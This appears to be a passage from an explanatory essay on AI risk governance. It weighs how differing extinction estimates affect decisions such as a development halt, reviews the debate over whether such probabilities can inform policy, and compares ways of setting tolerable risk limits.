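One participant in Rosenberg and colleagues' study thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". The two groups' median estimates of that chance were 1% and 32%, so if everyone had shared this view, the gap would hardly have mattered for policy.

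But some measures have such serious downsides that the reasons do matter. Suppose a government proposes to halt the development of more capable AI for a year. This would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, but it would also delay medical advances that would have saved a million lives. Counting only people alive today, the halt prevents 80,000 expected deaths on Ruth's estimate of 0.01% and 200 million on Peter's estimate of 25%, so Ruth votes against it and Peter votes for it.

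The break-even point is an extinction risk of 0.125%, at which a tenth of the expected deaths is one million. The median sceptic in the study finished at 0.12% and would find the cases for and against the halt almost equal. If the delay caused only 50,000 deaths, the break-even point would be about 0.006%, and both Ruth and Peter would support the halt. The committee can do this calculation for any measure, and it needs to argue about extinction only when the break-even point falls between the two estimates.

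Even if Ruth and Peter both vote for a halt, they still have to agree on when it ends. Ruth might support it because testers found a particular fault, and want to resume once engineers have fixed it. Peter might want to wait until somebody can show that more capable models will do what their developers intend. If their agreement leaves out these reasons, it will last only until engineers fix the fault.

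Choosing between present and future harms causes similar trouble. Ruth and Peter can both support an audit, because the same auditor can look at fraud and the security of the model's weights. But if the company has $10 million to spend on one or the other, there is no single measure that both can support. They can split the money, but each will think half of it is badly spent.

### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy?

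The break-even calculation still uses estimates of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on these at all. They see three ways in which a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic:

- From similar past events. The usual candidates, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, say almost nothing about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent AI.
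- From a theory. This works for asteroids, because physics and the record of small impacts let astronomers estimate the frequency of large ones. Nobody has an equivalent theory of AI.
- From personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

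A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Someone would have to check about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher. A forecaster who routinely gives one-in-a-million dangers a 1% probability could therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk run high, since people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it.

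The deeper objection is political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could accept, and a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide one. This objection doesn't apply to companies using such forecasts privately, so Ruth and Peter's committee could carry on. A regulator who wanted to ban the release of model weights would have a much harder case to make.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that everyone makes forecasts, including people who call a risk "negligible". Numbers at least make the claim clear, and they help show what would change someone's mind. In her example, one person puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack cuts off America's power for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance,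 moves to one in a thousand. The second had expected it and moves only to 10.2%.

The first person's numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times this person's starting estimate. But the mistake rather supports Hickman's point, because nobody could have found it if the person had said "very unlikely".

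Hickman also notes that Metaculus's estimated probability of Russia invading Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, 13 days before the invasion. The forecast was impressive, but invasions have many precedents and this one was only weeks away, so it doesn't answer the complaint about extinction. Her better argument is that forecasting helps people identify the events that would come before a catastrophe, so that governments can watch for those events and try to prevent them.

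If the uncertainty is too great for anyone to justify an extinction estimate of 10%, it is also too great to justify acting as if the figure were zero. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates, and Hickman reasonably asks which range. Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against using a single extinction figure to justify a burdensome restriction. Their case is much weaker against estimates for a specific route, like the one for epidemics, where researchers have a baseline and can test some of the steps.

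### Who may decide how much risk is tolerable

Even with perfect estimates, people would still have to decide how much risk to accept. That is a political choice, and expertise in AI doesn't entitle someone to make it for other people. The Delphi study's experts rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, and governments and developers of general-purpose AI as the most responsible for dealing with them. A company that sets its own risk limit decides how much danger other people must live with, and it makes more money if that limit is high.

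One remedy is for an elected government to set the risk limit, as British ministers did for Canvey Island. Voters who dislike the limit can then vote against the people who set it. However, a model released in California can harm people in Kenya, who have no vote there. Legislators may also prefer to leave out a numerical limit, as they did in the American state laws.

Other arrangements could make the choice fairer, though how well they would work for AI is a guess:

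- A panel of randomly chosen citizens hears from people like Ruth and people like Peter, then recommends a limit. The panel would need good estimates as well, since the public in the 2026 survey thought a 50-death event was only about half as likely as the experts did.
- A regulator publishes a draft limit with its expected costs and benefits, and has to answer objections before the limit takes effect.
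- Those most exposed, such as hospitals and power companies, get a formal say in the limits for models they depend on.
- The limit expires after two years unless the government renews it.

Until a government acts, the committee can at least have one group estimate the risk and another set the limit and publish it before the tests begin. If the same people do both, anyone who dislikes the result can adjust whichever number is easier to change. If Ruth has had a fair hearing and knows when she can reopen the question, she may accept a limit she wouldn't have chosen.

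### How the three approaches compare on agreement

| Approach | Evidence so far | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway-based assessment | Concrete harms interest both camps, and experts and superforecasters gave similar odds of a 50-death event | That a shared map leads people to the same decision |
| Capability thresholds | A test for dangerous abilities was the best question for narrowing the gap, but would close only about 5% of it | That people who sign a rule in advance will accept a result they dislike |
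| Expected-harm standards | British ministers and Parliament settled on a limit for one industrial area | That people who distrust an estimate will accept a decision based on it |

Each approach also has evidence against it. Two groups of malware experts disagreed about a single step of an attack, and Anthropic found that its thresholds mostly failed to create a consensus. Expected-harm standards are probably the hardest to accept, because people have to agree with both the estimate and the limit, but they make it obvious which of the two someone is rejecting.

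Pathways seem the most promising for agreement on facts, and thresholds for agreement on what to do, provided that both sides settle the rule before they see the result. But none of these studies measured whether people accept a decision that goes against them. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could recruit 60 people, half sceptical and half concerned, and give each a file on the same imaginary model, prepared with one of the three methods. Participants would write down what result would make them accept a release. The researchers would then reveal the result and count how many of those who dislike it stand by what they wrote.
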